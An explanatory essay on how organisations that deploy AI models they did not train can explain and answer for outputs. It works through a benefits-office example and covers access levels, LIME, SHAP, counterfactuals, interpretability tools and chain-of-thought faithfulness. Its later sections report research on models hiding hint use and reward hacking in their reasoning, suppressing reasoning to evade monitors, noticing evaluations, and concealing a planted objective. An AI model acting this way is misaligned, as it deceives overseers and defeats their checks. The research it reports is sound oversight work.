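# Explaining and answering for AI models that others have trained

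## What can a deployer see of a model it did not train?

A pretrained model is an AI model that has already been trained on a large body of data when the organisation that will use it receives it. The developer trains the model, the vendor supplies it, and the deployer uses it and acts on its outputs. The vendor may be the developer or another firm. Hospitals, banks, city governments and armed forces are all deployers. Few of them could build a leading general-purpose model themselves, since developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how the cities buy AI. Five of the cities had no capacity to develop their own.

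A deployer that did not train its model acts on the model's outputs, usually without having seen the training data and often without being able to inspect the model's inner workings. If an output harms someone, the deployer may still have to explain it to that person, a regulator or a court. How much it can explain depends largely on what the vendor provided and what records the deployer kept.

### How a developer makes a model

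Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number, called a weight, and the weights together determine how the model turns an input into an output. People don't set the weights by hand. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, a term that covers the weights and some other learned numbers. Anyone who opens a file of weights finds unlabeled numbers, and no line in the file corresponds to a rule, such as one about income or age.

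Training data are the examples the algorithm uses to set the model's weights. For a language model, they are mostly text from the internet, which the developer cleans, filters and strips of duplicates. In the first stage, pretraining, the model usually learns to predict a missing word or the next word in a passage. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and the dataset can be enormous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

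The developer then adjusts the model in post-training. It may train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning), or reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Finally, the developer or another firm builds a system around the model, with a user interface, written instructions that accompany every request, filters, and perhaps a connection to a database. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. A fault that a user notices can come from any of these stages. A deployer cannot find out what the training data contained by reading the weights, because the weights are not a copy of that data.

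Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, coined the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. They warned that every product built on such a model inherits its defects. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, consider whether to use one in medical imaging. A pretrained model saves researchers much of the work of collecting data, but they lose some ability to explain the result, because the model is so large, common explanation methods work poorly on it, and nobody tells them how uncertain its weights are. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and it concerns researchers who could have trained their own model, an option most deployers never had.

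### From the developer to the person affected

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes seven arrangements for producing an AI system, from a firm that does everything in-house to a firm that buys only the code and trains the model on its own data. What each company knows and controls depends on the arrangement. When a customer uses the model through an API, which sends inputs to the vendor's computers and returns outputs, the developer keeps a high level of control. The customer may understand the system in outline but lack the expertise to correct an error in the underlying model. When the customer receives the model and trains it further, the developer knows less about its final behaviour, but the customer still needs to know how the original was trained and tested.

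In an invented case, a developer trains a large language model. A software firm buys API access to it, adds instructions, a filter and a screen for caseworkers, and offers the result as a product for sorting benefit applications. The EU's AI Act calls such a firm a downstream provider. A city's benefits office, the deployer, buys the product through a reseller that already has a contract with the city. The office uses it to sort applications into three piles: probably eligible, incomplete, and probably ineligible. Caseworkers make the final decision, but they are busy and mostly confirm what the system suggests. The system sorts one applicant, who earns her living from two irregular jobs, as probably ineligible. A caseworker confirms this, and the office refuses her the benefit although she met every condition for it.

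The developer knows what was in the training data but knows nothing about the claimant, the software firm knows the instructions it wrote, and the office knows the benefit rules and has the claimant's file. Brown calls this the problem of "many hands", in which a small change by one company can alter what the whole system does and it becomes hard to say who was at fault for the harm.

The office cannot count on the others to fill the gaps either. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, vendors often refused to give the city access to weights and training data, and some refused to say how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could try products behind a vendor's paywall, and some vendors added AI features to software that a city was already paying for. The problem is older than language models. *Disclosure or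 Marketing?* (2026) cites a finding by the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman that governments consistently lacked access to basic facts about their AI systems, such as the data behind them.

### Levels of access

The usual terms for what an outsider can see of a model come from work on audits, which are structured examinations of a model by someone other than its developer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the levels of access as follows, and its terms fit a deployer just as well.

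- **Black-box access** lets a person design inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds some limited internal information. A common example is the probability that a language model assigned to each candidate for the next word.
- **White-box access** opens the whole model. The user can read the weights, record the activations (the values inside the network while it processes an input), compute gradients (how sensitive a result is to small changes in the numbers that feed into it) and train the model further.
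- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

Three of these forms of access can be ranked from least to most, but outside-the-box access is separate from that ranking. A person can have all the weights but know nothing about the data, or have detailed documentation of the data but no way to test the model. Casper and colleagues also describe an in-between form, de facto white-box access, in which outsiders can run any analysis they like on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. They argue that black-box access is too little for a serious audit.

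Developers release models in more ways than this vocabulary suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one released without restrictions, along with its weights, data and code. Deployers will mostly encounter the four below.

| Arrangement | What the deployer gets | What it does not get | Level of access |
|---|---|---|---|
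| Vendor's finished product | A form or screen that takes inputs and returns results, plus any documents the vendor supplies | The vendor's instructions and filters, the weights, the training data, and sometimes even the model's name | Black-box, to the system as a whole |
| API | A way to send its own instructions and inputs, and sometimes to fine-tune the model | The weights, the training data, and control over updates | Black-box, sometimes grey-box |
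| Open-weight download | The weights, on its own computers, in a copy that nobody else can change | Usually the training data and the training code | White-box |
| Fully open release with data | The weights, the training data and the code | Whatever the developer never published, such as internal test results | White-box and much of outside-the-box |

People often call the third arrangement "open source", which is misleading. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them but not for training them, and have a restrictive licence. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, comes close to the fourth arrangement, since anyone can download its weights, data and code, though the licence limits their use.

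A finished product may run on an open-weight model. The office could then have an expert study the public weights, but only if the vendor says which model it is. Access also does little for a deployer that lacks the skill to use it. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for a standard statistical measure of performance, then had no idea whether the number they gave was good.

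### Three things an explanation can be about

Suppose the applicant asks the office for an explanation. She could mean at least three things.

An applicant may want to know why the system put her application in the third pile. The answer would be a local explanation, which accounts for a single output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of a person who asks why a bank rejected their loan application. A local explanation can be fairly simple even when the model is not, because it only has to hold for that case and others close to it.

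A journalist or a council member would more likely ask how the system treats irregular earnings in general, which calls for a global explanation. A full global explanation describes the entire mechanism, the way a few equations describe the spread of an epidemic in a textbook model, but the same book says this is often impossible for complex models. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, notes that global methods commonly describe only parts of a model. A still less ambitious option is to measure the system's behaviour, which an office can do by running several hundred old applications through it and counting the errors. For many purposes, this count is more useful than an explanation of the mechanism.

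Someone may also ask how the model came to behave this way. Perhaps the post-training examples presented gaps between payslips as a sign of a bad claim. To find out, a researcher has to use training-data attribution, which traces behaviour to the training examples that caused it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such methods valuable because they let overseers study how harmful behaviour emerges.

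*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups methods differently, by what they attribute a single output to. Write *f(x)* for the model's output on an input *x*. One family of methods gives each feature *i* of the input a score φ*ᵢ(x)* for its influence on that output. Another gives each internal component *k* a score γ*ₖ(x)*, and a third gives each training example *j* a score ψ*ⱼ(x)*. A model's history can therefore bear on one person's case too. Some of these scores are much harder to obtain than others. An investigator can get φ*ᵢ(x)* most directly by changing or removing part of the person's application and sending it in again. Getting ψ*ⱼ(x)* most directly means deleting one training example, training the model again without it and comparing the results. Nobody will do that for each example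 when the model took months to train, so researchers use approximations that take less computation but generally still require the training data.

Answering one of these questions well may not answer the others. If the office learns that a missing payslip turned the decision against this applicant, it still does not know how many other people this has happened to.

### Explanation, transparency and accountability

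Writers on AI often use "explanation" and "transparency" as if they were interchangeable. An explanation is an account of why something happened. Transparency concerns what outsiders can know, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the transparency of an algorithm (whether people can know which factors shaped an output) from that of an institution (whether the company discloses its data, methods and safety measures). Even if a developer publishes its entire training set, everyone may still be unable to explain why the model refused a particular request.

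Most of the literature takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In his definition, an actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for applications built on language models, holds that accountability requires an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications. For the benefits office, these might be the office itself, an appeals tribunal, the benefit rules, a hearing, and an order to pay what it owes. The developer and the software firm are not on that list. They may have contractual obligations to the office, but the applicant has no obvious forum in which to hold them to account.

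*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that proponents of Bovens's account consider transparency and explainability necessary but not sufficient for accountability. It is easy to accept that they are not sufficient, but the claim that they are necessary needs some care. A tribunal can read the rules, see that the applicant qualified and reverse the refusal without learning anything about the model. It will want the office to justify its own conduct: why it chose this product, how it tested it and why a caseworker confirmed the result. An office that kept good records can answer these questions without seeing inside the model, but it will struggle to say whether the same error has affected other people or will happen again.

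### What the office could find out after the refusal

The table below lists what the office would want to know and how much of it the office could learn under each arrangement. We assume the office has, or can hire, people with the necessary skills.

| Question after the refusal | Finished product | API | Open-weight download | Fully open with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly went into the model, and what came out? | Only if the vendor logs and shares it | Yes, if the office kept records | Yes, if the office kept records | Yes, if the office kept records |
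| Can the office run the case again on the same version? | Only if the vendor agrees | While the vendor keeps that version running | Yes, if it kept its copy and settings | Yes, if it kept its copy and settings |
| Which details of the application drove the result? | Partly | Partly | Partly, with more methods | Partly, with more methods |
| Do similar applicants get wrong results too? | Yes, if the product allows test cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
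| Was the fault in the model or in the instructions and filters around it? | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| What inside the model produced the result? | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Did the training data cause it? | No | No | Rarely | Partly |
| Did the developer know of the weakness? | Only if it says so | Only if it says so | Only if it says so | Only if it says so |

Every entry in the third row is "partly". Under any arrangement, the office can alter an application and resubmit it, but Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based only on inputs and outputs often fail to identify what caused the result. The entries in the fifth row depend on who assembled the system. A buyer of a finished product cannot test the filter apart from the model, whereas an office that uses the API directly wrote the instructions itself and can change them one at a time.

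The fourth row may matter most to the public, and it does not require the weights. One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues bought a gunshot detection system from a vendor that neither shared performance evaluations nor advised on how to conduct them, so city staff devised their own measures and monitored the system themselves. The benefits office could similarly test its model on past applications whose correct outcomes it knows.

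The first two rows depend on what the office did before anything went wrong. Brown points to research suggesting that the most important accountability mechanism for AI is a saved, time-stamped copy of the system as it stood when the harm occurred. An office with downloaded weights can keep this copy itself, but one that uses an API or a finished product has to get the vendor to keep it, and has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. One IT director in the same study of US cities turned a product down after the vendor called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary". Her city's policy made approval by AI reviewers a condition of purchase. In cities where reviewers lacked this power, many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

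## Can an output be explained from inputs and outputs alone?

The office can alter an application and resubmit it under any arrangement, and researchers have built several standard methods on this idea. The methods produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output worked out afterwards. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes their shared procedure, in which a separate program, the explainer, sends the model many altered copies of a case and summarises how the outputs vary. The explainer needs only black-box access. Klaise and colleagues think such checks matter more with pretrained models, whose biases the deployer may inherit.

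The methods work best when the output is a number. Suppose the office's system gives each application a refusal score between 0 and 1, and puts everything above 0.55 in the "probably ineligible" pile. If the product shows only which pile an application is in, the office can still get a number by submitting the same application many times and counting the refusals, since a language model often gives different answers to identical inputs. A precise estimate takes many runs. With 100 runs, a true refusal rate of 0.50 will usually produce an estimate between 0.40 and 0.60.

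### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME produces local explanations. It creates a large number of variants of the application by removing or changing details, gets the model's score for each, and gives more weight to the variants closest to the original. It then fits a simple model to those scores, usually a weighted sum of a few details. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

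L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, πₓ measures closeness to the case x, L measures how badly g reproduces the scores of f near x, and Ω grows with the complexity of g. The result is a local surrogate, a model that approximates the original only for cases close to this applicant. The office can read its weights directly and might find, for example, that a gap between payslips pushes the score up and a long tenancy pulls it down.

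In one experiment, the three researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three did. An office might likewise discover that a score depends on the letterhead of a scanned payslip.

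### Shapley values

LIME's weights depend on how the explainer draws its variants and measures closeness. Shapley values instead use a fixed rule for dividing credit, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to split a group's winnings according to what each player contributed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularised the rule for AI models under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the facts in the application as the players and the score as the winnings.

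Let n be the number of facts, and v(S) the score when only the facts in the set S are present. The credit for fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. The second is the change in the score from adding i to S. A fact's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score from adding that fact, over every order in which the facts can enter one at a time.

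Suppose the explainer tests two facts about the applicant with two irregular jobs. Fact A is that there is a two-month gap between her payslips, and fact B is that she has a second employer.

| Facts present | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| A alone | 0.50 |
| B alone | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.80 |

Two facts can enter in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half. If A enters first, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.50, a change of 0.30. If it enters after B, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.80, a change of 0.50. A's credit is the average, 0.40. B adds 0.10 when it enters first and 0.30 when it enters second, so its credit is 0.20. The two credits add up to 0.60, the difference between the applicant's score and the score with neither fact. Shapley values always add up in this way, which is much of their appeal.

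The credits show that, on average over the two orders, the payslip gap moved the score twice as much as the second employer did. The two facts also reinforce each other, which can't be seen from the credits alone. Separately, the payslip gap adds 0.30 and the second employer adds 0.10, which would bring the score only to 0.60. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both facts are present, and the formula gives half of it to each.

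A second model might give 0.20 with neither fact, 0.60 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.80 with both. A always adds 0.40 and B always adds 0.20, so the credits are the same as before, but the models differ in what would change the applicant's result. With the line at 0.55, the first model would keep her out of the "probably ineligible" pile if either fact were absent, since her score would be 0.30 or 0.50. The second would keep her out if the payslip gap (A) were absent, but not if only the second employer (B) were, because A alone scores 0.60. An office that receives only the credits cannot tell which model it has, so it should ask for the four scores as well.

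The credits also do not give the model's reasons in the ordinary sense. A payslip gap might raise the score because the model treats it as a missing document or because the model links it with undeclared work, and the credit is 0.40 in both cases. The credit has no bearing on whether the gap is a lawful ground for refusing someone.

Two facts require only four scores, but twenty would require more than a million (2²⁰), so SHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations. If an API charges for each request, the size of that sample depends partly on the budget.

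### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant may find it easier to follow an explanation of the form "if this had been different, the result would have been different". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people such explanations, which they can do without revealing how their systems work. The explainer searches for the smallest change to the input that moves the output across the decision threshold. In the example, filling the payslip gap lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.30 and removing the second employer lowers it to 0.50, so either change alone is enough. Anyone with access to the system can check such an explanation by submitting the altered application.

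Klaise and colleagues suggest combining counterfactuals with "anchors", facts that keep the result the same whatever else changes. The office can use an anchor to judge how hard a refusal is to reverse by changing other facts. If a payslip gap alone keeps applications in the third pile almost regardless of income, the office has reason to raise this with the vendor.

A case usually has several counterfactuals, and someone has to choose which one to give the applicant. Telling her to give up her second job would be bad advice if the benefit rules allow two jobs. She already met every condition, so she needs a corrected decision rather than a list of things to change. In this case the counterfactual is more useful to the office than to her, because it is evidence that the system penalises something the rules permit.

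### Why these explanations can mislead

The scores depend on what "absent" means. An explainer usually cannot delete an applicant's employment history and has to put something else in its place. The baseline in the table is a person who has regular payslips and one employer. Suppose the vendor instead compares the applicant with other people who have two jobs. B is then present in every variant, the starting score is 0.30, A gets a credit of 0.50 and B gets nothing. Both calculations are correct, so an explanation is hard to interpret unless the reader knows its baseline. A vendor that would rather not discuss second jobs has an obvious reason to prefer the second baseline.

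The variants may also describe people who could not exist. If the explainer changes the number of employers from two to one but leaves both companies' payslips in the file, the application contradicts itself, and the score may reflect the contradiction. Klaise and colleagues point out that models often do badly on inputs unlike their training data. An explanation that relies on such inputs partly describes behaviour that no real applicant will encounter. Some counterfactual methods limit the search to realistic cases. The office could also have a caseworker write the variants by hand and keep every document consistent, though it would get a few dozen variants rather than thousands.

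A harder problem is that models can give the same answers through different mechanisms. One model might raise the score because a payslip gap means missing evidence, and another because gaps were common among fraud cases in its training data. The two might give the same answers on every application the office tries. A new variant may reveal the difference, such as an application in which an employer's letter fully explains the gap. But the office can run only a limited number of tests, and they will always miss some possible difference in mechanism. Methods that read a model's internal activity look for the mechanism more directly, but they need the weights.

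Slack and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can make a biased model look fair under both methods. A favourable LIME or SHAP report from a vendor is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

### Can the model explain itself?

With a language model, the office could ask why the application went into the third pile. The model would give a fluent reply, perhaps that the applicant had not documented her income well enough, but it would generate that reply as it does any other text. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that such a reply is almost certainly inaccurate, because a model has no knowledge of how it reaches its decisions.

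Text that the model produces before its answer is more promising. Many current models, called reasoning models, first write out intermediate steps (the chain of thought), which feed into the answer, so this text might be a faithful explanation, meaning one that gives the factors that actually produced the output. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can read the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer, and leaves faithfulness to other tests. Reasoning can do well on all of these measures and still omit a factor that decided the answer.

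Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a message that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers corrected for switches expected by chance. They then checked whether the written reasoning disclosed that the model had used the hint.

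Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, did so 39% of the time. For hints that raised safety concerns, such as the one about unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. The models disclosed hints less often on the harder of the two question sets. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so length is not a reliable sign of candour.

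The researchers also tried to make the reasoning more faithful by rewarding a model for correct answers on difficult problems. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one question set and 20% on the other. In another experiment, they trained models in six settings where a loophole earned a reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

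Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the hints are artificial, and that a model can use one without writing anything down. A model might leave a fuller record of its reasoning on a task too hard to do without written steps. This helps the benefits office little, because a caseworker's remark or a foreign-sounding name in the file can sway a model just as a hint does, without any long calculation.

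More recent measurements give higher figures, but they depend heavily on how faithfulness is measured. When *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic classifiers to the same kind of question, one rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and the other 82.6%. In every model family tested, hints that applied social pressure produced less faithful reasoning than hints that involved breaking a rule. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers from open-weight models that a misleading hint had swayed. The reasoning contained words referring to the hint in nearly 88% of cases, but the final answer did so in only a third. This keyword test is easier to pass than the one Chen and colleagues used, because reasoning can mention a hint without disclosing that the answer relied on it. Comparing the two papers' results therefore doesn't show that models have become three times as faithful.

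In 55.4% of those swayed answers, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. A deployer that receives only the answer would have missed all of these cases, and some vendors withhold the full reasoning or supply only a summary. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, tested whether a second model could catch an AI agent secretly doing a side task. Access to the agent's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, but by much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had full reasoning for GPT-5 and only summaries for Claude. It suggests that this may partly explain the difference, but also notes that monitors caught Claude very often without seeing any reasoning.

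Vendors have a reasonable argument for withholding a model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend that developers publish raw reasoning, because publication would put pressure on them to tidy it up. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes how rewarding reasoning that looks good during training may make it a less accurate record of how the model decides. Rewarding good-looking answers could have a similar effect, since the same weights often produce both the answers and the reasoning. But this argument applies only to publishing the reasoning. A vendor could still store it and share it in confidence with one customer after a disputed decision.

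### Visible reasoning in late 2026

The reasoning may soon become less useful even to a deployer that can read all of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests leading models before release. In December, it reported that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the technical report behind that publication, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

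*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about six minutes. AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

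Sorting a benefit application differs from solving a mathematics problem, but it would rarely take a caseworker 40 minutes. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of human work without writing out its steps may not need to write down what decided the case.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) investigated the causes at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that predicted text better after pretraining could also solve more problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. As recently as March 2026,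 OpenAI had found models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

The reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. If the reasoning behind a refusal mentions the applicant's nationality, the office has an excellent lead, but it learns very little from reasoning that leaves nationality out.

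AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. An obviously artificial application might therefore get a different result from a real one, which gives the office another reason to make the variants look ordinary whenever it alters inputs.

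*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method of looking for unstated reasons without relying on the model's own account. It applies to decisions much like the office's, such as whether to hire a candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. The method compares pairs of applications that differ in one respect and counts the pairs in which the decision flips. If 40 flips go against applicants with two employers and only 10 go in their favour, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the method tests many possible biases, it requires stronger evidence for each. It then discards any factor that the model mentioned in its reasoning, leaving those that affect decisions without being stated. The office could run the same comparison on its own applications, and might want to keep the discarded factors too, since they can also be biases.

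### Does the office need an explanation?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would instead use a model that people can read in full, such as a short list of rules. One such list predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again from age, sex and number of previous offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that may draw on more than 130 pieces of information.

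The benefits office looks like a very good case for Rudin's view. The law sets out the conditions for the benefit, and an ordinary program can apply them line by line and show which one an applicant failed. But Rudin's claim that readable models lose little accuracy is strongest for data in meaningful columns, such as age or income, and the office receives scanned payslips and letters. It could use a language model only to extract the monthly earnings from these documents and leave the rest to the program. A caseworker could then check "April: no earnings" against a payslip in seconds, instead of having to redo the whole assessment to check "probably ineligible".

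In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that, at least in medicine, careful evidence that a system works matters more than an explanation of how it works. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that convincing theories have often supported treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map on an X-ray can show which area influenced a diagnosis but not what in that area mattered, and a doctor may fill in the rest with a charitable guess. They think explanation methods can help developers find faults across many cases, but they would not rely on one to justify a decision about a single patient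 and call for thorough validation instead.

For the office, validation would mean counting errors on old applications group by group, because a good overall score can hide frequent errors in one group. Suppose the office tests the system on 1,000 applications and it gets 940 right. If 60 of the applicants had irregular earnings, and 18 of the 60 errors were on their applications, the system failed 30% of that group and fewer than 5% of everyone else. The vendor's own tests would not be enough, because they may come from places with different rules and applicants. The office would also have to repeat its tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

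Validation can also miss a mistake, because the test records may contain the same misleading pattern that the model learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. In the records, these patients did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A test on similar records would have counted the model's mistake as correct. The researchers noticed it because they had also trained a model whose rules they could read. Similarly, if caseworkers used to refuse people with irregular earnings by mistake, a system that copies them will score well against their old decisions. To detect this, the office would have to get experienced staff to decide a sample of old cases afresh, without seeing the earlier decision or the system's output.

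London's analogy is also weaker here than in a hospital. Doctors had to rely on results with aspirin because nobody knew how it worked, but a benefits office knows what makes a person eligible because the rules define it. Being right 94% of the time is a reason to use the system for sorting, but it doesn't explain to someone why they were refused.

Debevoise is less concerned, arguing that people cannot fully explain their decisions either. A loan officer can name the main factors behind a refusal but not the exact weight of each, and the firm thinks companies can already meet that standard for most uses of generative AI. The comparison is partly fair, but it assumes a tool that can report which factors weighed most, and the firm itself says a language model's report of this would be unreliable. The office would have to identify the factors by altering inputs, which has the problems described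 above. A model's quirks also affect every file, not just those handled by one loan officer.

The office can give reasons for a refusal without relying on the model, whatever legal rights to an explanation the applicant has. The system may decide which applications a caseworker reads first, provided it has passed the office's own tests. The caseworker then has to find the failed condition in the rules and the evidence for it in the file. A fluent paragraph from the model is risky at this stage because a busy caseworker can paste it into the refusal letter. The caseworker in this case would have found no failed condition if they had looked for one.

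## What do the weights reveal, and what needs the training data?

The office can alter applications to learn what affects the model's results, but this won't show how the model produces them. Suppose the office finds out that its product runs on an open-weight model and hires an expert to run a copy. Unlike an API customer, the expert can record the model's activations as it processes the applicant's file, change them, and see whether the result changes. But without the training data, the expert will struggle to find out why the model learned to mark down people with irregular earnings.

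### Reading and changing the activations

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from the activations. The expert might collect some files that mention a foreign employer and some that don't, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new files, the model represents that property at that layer. But the model may not use the property to sort applications. For example, it may need to recognise a foreign address to make sense of a letter, even if the address has no effect on the score.

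A probe finds only what the expert thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder is more open-ended. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. If **a** stands for the activations at one point in the file, the autoencoder approximates them as

**a** ≈ **b** + f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + … + fₖ**dₖ**

Each **d** is a fixed pattern of activations, each f is the strength of that pattern at this point in the file, and **b** is a constant. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any one input. Researchers call the patterns features, and name each one by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. One feature might respond to gaps in employment. The names are guesses, and the sum is approximate, so it may leave out something that affected the result.

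Two other tools turn activations into words. The logit lens shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at a middle layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences, and like any language model, it can be wrong.

To learn whether a feature affects the result, the expert has to intervene. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The expert could take the activations from a run on a file with no payslip gap, insert them at one layer while the model processes the applicant's file, and see whether the refusal score falls. By repeating this at many layers and positions, researchers can trace a circuit, the set of components that carries a piece of information from the input to the output.

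In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) located a behaviour in a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, which favoured cats or eagles in its answers after they fine-tuned it. The fine-tuning left the original weights alone and added changes on top, which the researchers could switch on or off at each word. Most of the preference remained when the changes were on only at the name "Qwen" in the model's standing instructions, and it nearly vanished when they were on everywhere else. Copying activations from the fine-tuned model's earlier layers into a model without the preference recreated it.

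This is good evidence of a cause, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed one thing. But the model was small, and they knew which behaviour they were looking for. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues noted that researchers usually analysed circuits in small, simplified networks. They called it "a tall order" to do the same for the complex behaviour of a model with many billions of weights.

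### Can an investigator find a hidden behaviour?

Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to behave in some hidden way and another group tries to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process instead of what the scores were meant to measure, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model with one planted objective, and the teams had reason to expect that there was something to find. A benefits office wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and it could do harm by rejecting a sound product as well as by trusting a faulty one.

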